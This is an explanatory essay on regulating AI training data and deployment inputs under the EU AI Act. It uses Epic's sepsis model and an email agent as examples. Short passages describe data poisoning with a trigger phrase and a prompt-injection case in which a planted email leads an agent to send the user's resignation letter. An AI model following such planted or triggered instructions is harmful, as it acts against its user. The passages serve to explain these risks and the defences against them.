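# Regulating Training Data and Regulating Deployment Inputs for AI Safety

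## Training data and deployment inputs: what each is and what can go wrong

Training data are the examples developers use to set an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Deployment inputs are whatever the finished system receives or fetches in use, such as a scan, a typed request, a web page or a sensor reading. Either can cause an AI system to fail, and lawmakers and engineers have aimed safety measures at both. For example, a government can require a software company to train a diagnostic model on records from many kinds of patient, and require the hospital that runs the model to check the records going into it. European law calls the company the provider, because it develops the system or puts it on the market, and the hospital the deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority.

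### How developers make a model and how it runs

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable parameters, written *y* = *f*(*x*; *θ*), where *x* is the input, *θ* the parameters and *y* the output. During training, a computer runs the function on many examples, measures how far each output is from the desired answer, and adjusts *θ* to reduce the average error. In a neural network, the kind of model behind today's chatbots, *θ* consists of weights, which are the strengths of the connections between simple processing units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the patterns a network picks out come from this adjustment during training; nobody writes them by hand.

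A model can do well on its training examples by memorising their quirks, so developers hold other examples back. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, separates three sets, and the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page are a fair guide to ordinary practice. Training data fit the learnable parameters. Validation data help developers tune what training does not adjust by itself, such as the size of the model, and show whether it has merely memorised. Testing data give an independent check of performance before release. Legal duties on "training data" often cover all three. (Medical researchers use "validation" more loosely, for almost any trial of a finished model on new patients.)

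The parameters *θ* normally stay fixed after release. Inference, which means running the finished model on a new input *x*, does not change *θ*. A fault in the training data can therefore show up in any later output, for any user, while a fault in an input affects only the output that the model computes from it. A broken laboratory feed may spoil thousands of outputs in a night, but the model works as before once a technician repairs the feed. This distinction is less clear when a system stores its inputs or a developer later trains on them.

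Article 3(33) of the AI Act defines input data as data "provided to or directly acquired by an AI system" from which the system produces an output. The words "directly acquired" cover a picture from a car's own camera and a web page that a program opens but no person chose. The European Union did not change this definition when it amended the Act in July 2026.

### A hospital model that predicts sepsis

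Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want early warning of it. Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, offers a sepsis prediction model that may be the most widely installed machine-learning model in health care. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the model's second version at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States.

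Epic first developed the model on records from three health systems other than Mass General Brigham, and chose its architecture, inputs and training settings. The Mass General Brigham team then matched each input to a field in its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 adult hospital encounters from January to May 2023. A wrong match would feed the model the wrong quantity from then on. The training data also included a label marking each encounter as septic or not, according to a published definition called Sepsis-3. The model is a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, a long series of small decision trees in which training fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones.

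In a test from March to August 2024, the model ran on new patients. Every 15 minutes it computed a score from 0 to 100 for each adult in hospital, using age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments, medication and procedures. The hospital stored the scores but did not show them to clinicians. Blank fields also affected what the model received. Where the record had nothing under oxygen delivery, the software entered "room air". It left other gaps blank, which this kind of model can handle.

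People choose the threshold at which a score would raise an alert. A threshold of 9 gave the best balance between missed cases and false alarms by one standard measure. At that threshold, the model flagged 21.2 per cent of the 198,494 encounters. It caught 82.4 per cent of the septic encounters, typically 3.4 hours ahead, but only 11.4 per cent of the flagged encounters were septic.

Once a hospital switches alerts on, they can also affect the data. A clinician who gets an alert may order cultures and antibiotics sooner, and those orders help determine who counts as septic in the next batch of records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied the same version in live use at four US health systems and notes that this could have inflated the model's measured accuracy. The study found no significant change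 in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely.

### An agent that reads and answers email

An agent is an AI system that plans steps and uses tools, such as a browser, email or code, to carry out a task. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLMs are large language models. Agent mode in OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser, for example, clicks and types on web pages as the user would, including in the user's webmail.

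The language model inside such an agent is first pre-trained on billions or trillions of examples that developers gather from across the internet and filter to remove duplicates and some harmful material. Post-training adds worked examples, people's judgements of the model's outputs, automatic checks of whether an answer was right, and a growing amount of synthetic text. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that the company also trained a second model to plant malicious text where the agent would encounter it in simulation, then trained the agent on the attacks that worked. The training data therefore included material that would normally arrive as a deployment input.

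Suppose the user now asks for an out-of-office reply. That request is only a small part of what the model receives, as Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) points out for the company's own coding agent. The input also includes the developer's standing instructions, tool descriptions, reference files and saved memories. The model outputs a command to open the inbox, and ordinary software runs the command and adds the messages to the input. The model then computes its next step from the longer input, and the cycle repeats until a reply goes out. Every email, attachment, calendar invitation and web page that the agent opens is input data in the Act's sense, and a stranger may have written any of it.

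### Predictive and general-purpose systems

The sepsis model performs a single task. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) call such systems task-specific in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, though many others call them predictive. Developers train them on inputs paired with correct answers, and test them on withheld pairs of the same form. The test has an obvious target and a bounded range of inputs, and two evaluators with the same data should get the same result.

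The model behind an email agent is trained differently. Its developers hide words in ordinary text and train it to fill them in, a method called self-supervision because the text itself supplies the correct answers. The training specifies no other task, but the same model can then summarise a contract or write code, and a second company can adapt it for a job its developers never considered. There is no held-out set of correct answers for testing whether the model answers email well, so developers test general abilities instead. Wang and colleagues note that the test tasks often bear little resemblance to what people do with the models.

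Training data is easier to inspect and disclose for a sepsis model than for a model trained on a large part of the web. The review *Artificial Intelligence-Based Predictive Modeling for Early Detection of Sepsis in Hospitalized Patients* reports that most sepsis models need between 5 and 20 routine inputs, a list an inspector could go through in an afternoon. Wang and colleagues cite a New Mexico bill, HB 60, that would require disclosure of the sources or owners of the data sets and of the factors in the data behind an output. A sepsis vendor could provide this information, but the maker of a model trained on much of the web could hardly begin to. Deployment inputs are also easier to check for a sepsis model, since a body temperature of 400 degrees is plainly an error, while sentences have no valid range to check against.

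### What can go wrong

Several failures start in the training data. The simplest is *missing populations*. Mass General Brigham trained its sepsis model on adults and runs it on adults. If someone moved it to a children's ward, its parameters would not reflect that a healthy toddler's heart rate would be alarming in a 50-year-old man.

*Wrong labels* are harder to spot because the records look complete. Under Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues computed it, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis everyone missed is therefore labeled as not septic, and a model trained on such labels learns to repeat the doctors' oversights.

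*Planted examples*, or data poisoning, are faults that someone deliberately puts in the training data. An attacker might publish pages in which an odd phrase is always followed by an instruction and obedience to it, hoping that a developer will collect them as training text. The resulting model could behave well for months, until it processes an email containing the phrase and follows the instruction after it.

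*Dangerous knowledge* is a different problem because the data may be accurate. A model trained on correct instructions for growing a pathogen can reproduce them for anyone who asks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts that in 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

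Other failures arise during deployment. Under *changed conditions*, which researchers call distribution shift, a system receives data that differ from its training and test data. Epic's first sepsis model used the same fixed coefficients everywhere, but its performance varied across the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. The probability that it ranked a random septic patient above a random non-septic one ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Differences in the complexity of patients' illnesses and in how common sepsis was probably explain part of that range.

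*Malformed inputs* are missing, garbled or in the wrong unit. *Evaluating the Predictive Potential of an AI-Driven Deep Learning Model* describes a Korean sepsis model that fills a gap with the last recorded value, or with a normal value if there is none. This is reasonable on a quiet ward, but it makes an untested patient look healthy on that measure. For the second version of its sepsis model, Epic instead advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available. At the University of Michigan, this left 30.1 per cent of septic encounters without a usable score before onset.

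An email agent may read *hostile instructions* planted in a message, an attack called prompt injection. In OpenAI's demonstration, the user asks for an out-of-office reply, but the agent finds a planted email telling it to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The agent sends the letter and never writes the out-of-office reply. OpenAI found this exploit with its own automated attacker and used it to strengthen the agent's defences.

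*False live information* misleads the agent without containing a command. For example, a customer asks when a parcel will arrive, and the agent gives the wrong day because the tracking page it opens is a week out of date. *Harmful requests* come from the user, who might tell the agent to write to two hundred pensioners posing as their bank. That input is well formed and matches what the user intends.

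A model can fail even when its training data and deployment inputs are accurate. Its developers may choose the wrong outcome to predict. Dutta and colleagues counted 5,832 septic encounters under Sepsis-3, 3,881 under a public-health surveillance definition, and 2,366 under the definition based on US hospital quality reporting. Cleaner records would not settle which definition a hospital should want its model to use. Developers can also choose the wrong inputs. The first version of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotics as a predictor. The entries may all have been correct, but a doctor who has prescribed antibiotics already suspects an infection and gains little from the alert.

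Harm can also come from the context of use, meaning the users, place, task, permissions and surrounding systems. A threshold of 9 produces nearly eight false alarms for every true one, so nurses could learn to ignore the screen. An agent that can send mail without approval does more damage with the same mistake than one that must wait for a person to approve it.

### Rules and controls

A rule is a legal duty that an authority can enforce against a named party. A control is a technical measure that changes which data reach a model or what the system can do with its output. The AI Act contains rules on both training data and deployment inputs for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or in certain medical devices. Article 10 requires providers to develop these systems using training, validation and testing sets that meet quality criteria. Article 26(4) requires deployers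 to ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies (European Commission, *Article 26*). Neither duty applies yet. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the July 2026 amendment delayed the high-risk obligations by 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for regulated products.

Developers apply controls at the same points of entry. They remove dangerous passages from text before training, filter out harmful requests to a finished model, or require an agent to get permission before it sends anything. Many combine several of these safeguards so that one can fail without the whole system failing. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth.

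A rule may leave the choice of safeguard open, and a company may adopt a safeguard that no rule requires. In both cases, the safeguard is only effective to the extent that the person applying it can control the data. Article 26(4) of the EU AI Act binds a deployer only "to the extent the deployer exercises control over the input data". A hospital has a good deal of control over its own blood tests, but a firm that runs an email agent has very little over what strangers write to it.

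## What the law requires of training data and of inputs

The AI Act regulates the provider's data sets in Article 10 and the deployer's inputs in Article 26(4), and other duties in the Act connect the two. For example, the provider must tell deployers what inputs the system needs, and both must monitor how it performs in use.

Under the July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, these duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. They begin on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that need outside approval under EU safety law, such as many medical devices. *Digital Omnibus on AI* sets out both dates. According to the amendment's preamble, technical standards and national authorities were not ready for the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026.

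Many systems will stay outside the rules even then. If a high-risk system is already on the market when its date arrives, the Act applies to it only after a significant change in design. According to the preamble, one unit sold before that date is enough, and the provider may keep selling units of the same type and model. The exemption also covers deployers, since the amended Article 111 applies to all "operators". A private hospital running an older sepsis model would have no duties under Article 26(4), although the model's age doesn't affect the quality of the hospital's blood tests. The exemption may also discourage retraining, because a regulator could treat a model retrained on recent patients as a changed design. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

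### The provider's duties on training data

Under Article 10, a provider's training, validation and testing sets must be relevant to the system's intended purpose and "sufficiently representative", with as few errors and gaps as possible. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, also requires the data to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the provider intends the system to run. Article 42 presumes that a provider meets this requirement if it trained and tested the system on data that reflect that setting.

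The provider defines the intended purpose, however, so it can narrow the duty by narrowing the purpose. A company that sells a sepsis model for adult wards in large city hospitals needs no records of children or patients in rural clinics. That is sensible as long as customers use the model only in those wards.

Article 10 also requires the provider to examine the data's origin, labelling, cleaning and gaps, and whether biases could harm anyone. The provider must also state its assumptions about what the data measure. For a sepsis model trained on Sepsis-3 labels, one such assumption is that any patient not both tested and treated for infection did not have sepsis. Stating this assumption would let an inspector ask why the provider believes it, though it would not correct any labels.

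To find a bias against an ethnic group, a provider may need to know which patients belong to it, and data protection law restricts the use of that information. The amendment's new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems use it where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under conditions that include deleting it afterwards. Deployers now have the same permission because, as the preamble notes, their actions can also cause bias. For deployers, however, this is only a permission, so Article 4a does not oblige a bank to check whether its inputs disadvantage a minority.

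### The provider's duties on inputs

Article 13 requires the provider to write instructions for use. These must state the accuracy the provider measured, the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it and, where appropriate, the specifications for the input data. For a sepsis model, the instructions might list the unit for each laboratory value and warn, as Epic does, against relying on first-hour scores when there is no blood count.

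A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and, under Article 26(5), use them to monitor the system. Its monitoring therefore depends heavily on how well the provider writes them. If the instructions do not mention that a new brand of scanner could impair the model's performance, a hospital has little reason to check for this.

Article 15 concerns accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it covers both kinds of data. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in its surroundings, which would include a broken laboratory feed. Where appropriate, the provider must also take measures against data poisoning, against tampering with pre-trained components, and against inputs that someone has designed to make the model err. Lawmakers adopted this list in 2024 and did not name prompt injection. The article's broader duty, to resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses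 to alter a system's outputs, is wide enough to include it. (A further clause deals with systems that keep learning from their own outputs.)

If a provider's product also satisfies the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, regulators must treat the system as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 to the extent that the product's formal declaration covers them.

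### The deployer's duties

Article 26(4) requires inputs to be "sufficiently representative", the phrase Article 10 uses for training data. This is an odd test for inputs because representativeness is a property of a set. It can be applied to a month of hospital records but hardly to one patient's scan. The natural reading is that the inputs, taken together, should resemble the cases the provider intended the system to handle.

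According to the European Commission, a deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk even when used as instructed must also tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and stop using the system. After a serious incident, the deployer must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Banks and other financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules of financial law.

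Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control them. The Act does not generally require those logs to contain the inputs, but logs for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a street, must include the input that led to a match. For other systems, an investigator might be able to tell from the logs when the system ran but not what inputs it processed.

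Article 72 requires providers to carry out post-market monitoring by collecting and analysing performance data throughout a system's life and using them to check that it still complies. The amendment did not postpone this article, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start on the later dates, so in practice the monitoring duty will start then too. The provider also needs a written monitoring plan, for which the Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III date.

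Deployers will hold much of the evidence for this monitoring, but Article 26(5) obliges them to inform the provider only "where relevant". A hospital that gets fewer sepsis alerts after changing its laboratory might consider the drop unimportant and never report it.

### What an inspector can ask to see

| Article | Who must act | Data concerned | Evidence for an inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Provider | Training, validation and testing sets | Records of origin, selection, labelling and cleaning; the data sets themselves |
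| 13 | Provider | Inputs the system needs | Instructions for use |
| 15 | Provider | Poisoned training data; faulty or manipulated inputs | Test reports and descriptions of security measures |
| 26(4) | Deployer | Inputs it controls | No prescribed record |
| 26(5) and (6) | Deployer | The system in operation | Logs; incident reports |
| 72 | Provider | Performance after release | Monitoring plan and the data collected under it |

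Authorities can get much stronger evidence about a provider's compliance than about a deployer's. A provider has to draw up technical documentation before it sells the system, and Article 74 also gives national authorities access to the data sets. They can get the source code too, but only if testing and the other evidence are insufficient. A deployer has to cooperate with the authorities, but Article 26 does not require it to record how it checked its inputs, so a hospital that screens every laboratory value could hand over much the same file as one that screens none. Providers and deployers both face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for smaller firms.

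When one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, usually carries out inspections. Its officials may enter the company's premises, copy data, order the company to preserve records and demand access to the system. If the company keeps refusing, they can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover. The office's exclusive power does not cover an unrelated business that uses the system, and national authorities still supervise that business. Investigating a bad output could therefore require the AI Office to examine the model and a national authority to examine the inputs the customer supplied.

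### When the system fetches its own data

Article 26(4) binds a deployer only "to the extent the deployer exercises control over the input data". Suppose an employer gives an AI recruitment agent a job description and 200 CVs, and the agent searches the web for each applicant and ranks them. One applicant shares a name with a convicted fraudster, and the agent reads a newspaper report about the fraudster.

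The employer clearly controls the job description and the choice of which CVs to upload. Whether it controls the newspaper report depends on how the clause is read. It did not choose the page and may not know that the agent opened it, but it may have been able to switch off web search or limit the agent to a list of approved sites. The words "to the extent" support counting these settings as control, since they imply that control is a matter of degree. The word "exercises" supports the opposite reading, because an employer that leaves every setting at its default has the power to restrict the agent but arguably does not exercise it. On that reading, it would owe less than a careful competitor that drew up a list of sites.

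Article 10 does not help the applicant, because the report was never in a training, validation or testing set. Article 15 requires the provider to make the system resilient, perhaps by having it check identities before it uses a page, but a provider can do that reasonably well and still miss this case. Article 26(5) requires the employer to stop using the system once it has reason to suspect a risk, but it may already have rejected the applicant by then. On the narrow reading, then, nobody has to ensure that the fetched page is relevant to the person the system is assessing.

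If the agent runs on the provider's servers, the employer may not control the logs, and the provider has to keep them instead. An applicant could then complain to an employer that has no record of what the agent read.

The wider reading seems better, because often only the employer can decide whether a hiring decision needs the open web. The Commission could adopt this reading in the guidelines on Article 26 that the amendment requires it to write.

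### Standards that would give the words a measure

The phrase "sufficiently representative" sets no numerical target. Lawmakers left that detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, has a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities start by assuming that it meets the requirements the standard covers.

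The first standard to take effect does not settle what good data are, so a company could follow it and still not know, for example, how many patients over 80 its training set needs. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a standard on quality management, which concerns how a provider organises and documents its work under Article 17. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, records that the standard took effect on 14 October 2026, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal.

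The draft that might help is prEN 18284. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page on the project by the German standards institute DIN, it will provide metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. Davenport, the working group's convenor, outlined the June 2025 draft in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. That draft had sections on poisoned data and poisoned labels, on maintaining and retiring data sets, and on the "semantic independence" of test data. Semantic independence presumably means that test examples should differ in substance from training examples, since a test record that merely rewords a training record would make a model look better than it is.

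In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization*, a Luxembourg government data sheet, still listed this draft as under development, along with others on bias, logging and transparency. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as the publication date for the cybersecurity standard. None of the drafts on the Luxembourg list is mainly about the deployer's inputs, though DIN describes prEN 18284 as covering "any data".

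CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up the development of standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets out measures that let a draft skip the formal vote if it is approved in the public enquiry, with comments from the enquiry held over for the next version. The law firm CMS reports objections that a smaller drafting group and compressed steps weaken consensus. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that the process was still attracting criticism on 27 November. The complaint matters because a metric for "representative" would in practice determine which people a data set may leave out.

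### General-purpose models

Article 10 does not apply to a general-purpose model as such. Article 53 requires the model's provider to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, following the AI Office's template. This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The provider must list the main data sets, the types of content and the most heavily used web domains, and state whether it used customers' data or synthetic data. Lawmakers intended the summary mainly for copyright holders, such as a newspaper that can use it to see that a developer copied its site. A safety inspector will rarely be able to determine from the summary whether the training data contains a poisoned page.

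Both regimes apply when a company builds a high-risk product on another firm's model. A start-up that sells a hiring tool based on a large language model must satisfy Article 10 for the data sets used in development, but it has probably never seen the text on which the model was pre-trained. The amended Article 25(4) requires a written agreement in which the supplier commits to providing the information and technical access that the start-up needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model. It is unclear how much a model developer must reveal about its pre-training data under such an agreement, and a start-up has little bargaining power.

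### Two other designs: China and California

China's GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, sets security requirements for generative AI services, including numerical checks on training data and monitoring of what users type. The "T" marks a recommended standard, so it is not binding by itself. However, providers of public chatbots must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, who refer to such standards when they judge an application.

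The standard grew out of TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024. Under that document, a developer samples each source before collecting from it, and rejects the source if more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or harmful. Reviewers then read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole corpus, of which at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. Software also checks at least a tenth of the corpus, of which at least 98 per cent must be acceptable. Once the service is running, it screens users' messages with keywords and classifiers, and suspends a user who enters prohibited material three times in a row or five times in a day.

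An inspector can check such numbers far more easily than whether data is "sufficiently representative". But they measure whether text is acceptable to the state, including politically, not whether the corpus suits a task. A medical chatbot's corpus could pass every test while containing no text about children. Sampling also finds only common faults. If someone plants 250 pages in a corpus of a billion pages, a sample of 4,000 has about a one in a thousand chance of containing any of them.

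California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires only disclosure. A developer that offers Californians a generative AI system released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 must post a high-level summary of its training data. The summary includes the sources or owners of the data sets, the approximate number of data points, whether the data contain personal information or copyrighted material, how the developer cleaned them, and whether it used synthetic data. The law sets no minimum quality for the data, places no duty on deployment inputs, and contains no penalty of its own. It relies on buyers and journalists to read the summaries closely. A buyer could learn, for example, that a model's data end in 2023 and choose another model.

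### Who should bear the duty

The argument for putting the main burden on providers rests largely on scale. If a sepsis model has learned from bad labels, its developer can correct them once for every hospital that uses it. The hospitals could not do this themselves, because they don't have the training data and most have no one who could retrain the model. The developer also decides what the instructions warn about.

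But the developer does not see local conditions. Epic's first sepsis model performed very differently across four health systems, although its coefficients were the same in each, and nobody could have predicted those differences from the training data alone. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, go further and place the burden of proof on the institution that relies on an output. They describe an employer whose software accurately predicts how long employees stay. The employer takes a short predicted stay as a sign that an applicant lacks diligence, and rejects the applicant. The forecast may be right, but it reflects working conditions and other job offers as well as character, and only the employer chose to treat it as a measure of character.

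More representative data would not necessarily repair this. Mukundan and colleagues use a standard result about omitted variables. Suppose a student's university mark *Y* depends on an admission test score *X*₁ and on school quality *X*₂, with true weights *β*₁ and *β*₂. If a linear model sees only the test score, the weight *b*₁ that it learns differs from the true one by

*b*₁ − *β*₁ = *β*₂ · Cov(*X*₁, *X*₂) / Var(*X*₁).

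The fraction on the right is the average rise in school quality for each extra point on the test. With illustrative values of 0.3 for *β*₁, 0.5 for *β*₂ and 0.4 for the fraction, the model gives each test point a weight of 0.5, of which 0.2 is due to school quality. This weight holds for the whole population, so data on every student in the country would yield the same 0.5. The model may predict marks quite well, but a university that treats its output as a measure of a student's capacity to learn is marking students down for having attended weaker schools.

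The proposed remedy is a "Validity Case", a document in which the institution states the claim it bases a decision on, the evidence for that claim and its limits. If the evidence is insufficient, the institution must narrow the use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider the decisions it affected. This would fill the empty cell beside Article 26(4) in the table above. It would also heavily burden a small employer, which would probably ask the vendor to write the document.

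In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor questioned the focus on developers for a different reason. A model asked to write a persuasive email, for example, cannot distinguish marketing from phishing, because the malicious part is often in a link or attachment that the sender adds. More training cannot supply that information. They conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, such as in the filters that email services already run.

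The argument is persuasive for ordinary text, but weaker for outputs that are harmful in almost anyone's hands. One example is the Act's 2026 amendment, which since 2 December 2026 has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaches the ban if generating such material is the system's purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The preamble suggests data cleaning, refusal training and filters on users' requests, so the provider may work on the training data, the inputs or both, provided the result is adequate. A deployer breaches the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

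Narayanan and Kapoor are partly right even here, because whether an intimate image of an adult is lawful depends on consent, which the picture does not show. Under the preamble, a provider whose system is meant for such images should therefore build in a way to collect and prove consent.

Another reply is that when anyone can download a model's weights, the person running it can remove any filter around it, so a duty on the deployer depends on the deployer's willingness to comply. Any remaining protection has to come from what the developer did before release. This limits how far a regulator can rely on defences at the point of use, though it does not refute the claim that safety depends on context.

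Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, accept that risk depends on use but want regulators to look first at training data. They would judge the data by its fit with the intended use, because a model trained on North American medical literature may fail on records from rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa. They propose that developers disclose the coverage, origin and age of their data so that an industry body or a government institute can rate a model for particular uses. Ratings could expire, sooner in some fields than in others. They count the EU AI Act among laws that treat computing power as a proxy for risk. That is true of its rules for the largest general-purpose models, but its high-risk rules already depend on use, and Article 10(4) requires much the same fit between data and use that Frazier and Reddie propose.

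Such a rating would still compare the data with an expected setting, and a hospital can always differ from that setting. Mass General Brigham dealt with this by training Epic's model on its own patients. A hospital that did the same in Europe could become the provider, with all the duties of Article 10, if the retraining was a substantial modification that the original developer's assessment had not foreseen. The amended Article 25 would then require the original developer to hand over technical documentation, give access for testing, and disclose known limitations and failure modes.

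## Representative training data and its limits when conditions change

Article 10 of the AI Act sets no numerical test for representative data, so developers rely on checks that medical researchers already use. These checks catch many faults before release, but they can only cover the patients, equipment and illnesses that exist at the time.

### Checking a data set before release

The simplest way to check whether training data are representative is to count who is in them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for six public collections of chest X-rays in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. Black patients make up 15.6 per cent of the Boston collection but 5.4 per cent of the one from Stanford. People aged 80 and over make up 22.6 per cent of a collection from Alicante but less than 1 per cent of one from Bethesda, Maryland, so a model trained only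 on the Bethesda images would learn little about the chests of people that old. Four of the six collections do not give patients' race, so nobody can check whether they are racially representative.

Checks on whether training data is representative should also cover the equipment that produced it. The review *Artificial Intelligence in the Detection, Characterization, and Management of Renal Masses* describes an MRI model that did worse on scanners not made by GE. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) mentions a hip-fracture model that relied on which scanner and technician had produced the image. In a test at the same hospital, this reliance can look like skill at detecting fractures. If the hospital sends its emergency cases to one machine, recognising that machine helps the model predict fractures until the hospital replaces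 the machine.

Checking the labels requires comparing a sample of them with the full records. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 random patient records to confirm that their software applied the sepsis definitions correctly. A sample that small can reliably reveal only frequent errors. If 5 per cent of the labels were wrong, there would be about a one in six chance that the sample included no wrong labels. A label can also match the record and still measure the wrong thing. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher there criticises Epic for defining sepsis by billing codes alone. According to Finlayson and colleagues, hospitals have documented more sepsis because of differences in what they are paid for sepsis and for other causes of death, so such codes partly reflect payment rules.

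Results by subgroup can reveal a weakness that the overall result hides. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a patient with the disease above one without it. In the Mass General Brigham test, the second version of Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.89 over all patients under the Sepsis-3 definition, and between 0.88 and 0.92 in every racial group. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, it was only 0.75. Two thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and fewer than 0.3 per cent of those involved sepsis. Much of the high overall score therefore comes from ranking people with minor complaints below the seriously ill. A developer who broke the results down only by race and sex would have missed the weaker performance among admitted patients.

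A subgroup table is still misleading if the test data share a quirk with the training data. As Mukundan and colleagues point out, randomly splitting one data set can leave the same quirk in both parts. Testing at an outside hospital reduces this risk. In *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) trained four image models to find the spread of cancer in tissue slides from four hospitals, then tested them on slides from a fifth hospital with a different protocol. The AUROC fell by 7 per cent on average, and the Brier score, which measures the error in predicted probabilities, rose by 22 per cent.

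A developer who runs these checks and acts on the results can fix many problems that start in the data, such as a missing age group, a miscoded diagnosis or a shortcut that works at only one hospital. The checks will miss a group that nobody thought to count and any change that comes after the last test.

### Three ways conditions can change

Let *P*(*X*) describe how often each kind of input occurs, *P*(*Y*) how often each correct answer occurs, and *P*(*Y* | *X*) how likely each answer is to be correct for a given input. The subscript *s* marks the training setting and *t* the setting of use. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of distribution shift by what changes and what stays the same.

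In covariate shift, the inputs change but their meaning does not:

*P*ₛ(*X*) ≠ *P*ₜ(*X*), while *P*ₛ(*Y* | *X*) = *P*ₜ(*Y* | *X*).

A model trained mostly on elderly patients may do badly when a hospital uses it on younger ones, because it has learned from few young patients. If the same findings still point to the same diagnosis in younger patients, adding more of them to the training data should help.

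In prevalence shift, also called label shift, a disease becomes more or less common but each case looks as it did before:

*P*ₛ(*Y*) ≠ *P*ₜ(*Y*), while *P*ₛ(*X* | *Y*) = *P*ₜ(*X* | *Y*).

In concept shift, the same input calls for a different answer:

*P*ₛ(*Y* | *X*) ≠ *P*ₜ(*Y* | *X*).

Guan and colleagues give the example of a new clinical guideline that changes the label for the same patient features. Collecting more cases from before the guideline would only add outdated labels.

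Prevalence shift also changes *P*(*Y* | *X*), because a fever is more likely to mean influenza during an influenza epidemic. But if the cases look the same, a hospital that knows the new prevalence can correct the model with arithmetic. Suppose a model was trained at a hospital where 10 per cent of patients have sepsis, and it gives a patient a risk of 30 per cent. At a hospital where 20 per cent have sepsis, the starting odds are 1 to 4 instead of 1 to 9, which multiplies the patient's odds by 2.25 and raises the risk to 49 per cent. A hospital cannot correct for concept shift this way, because the new answers cannot be worked out from the old data.

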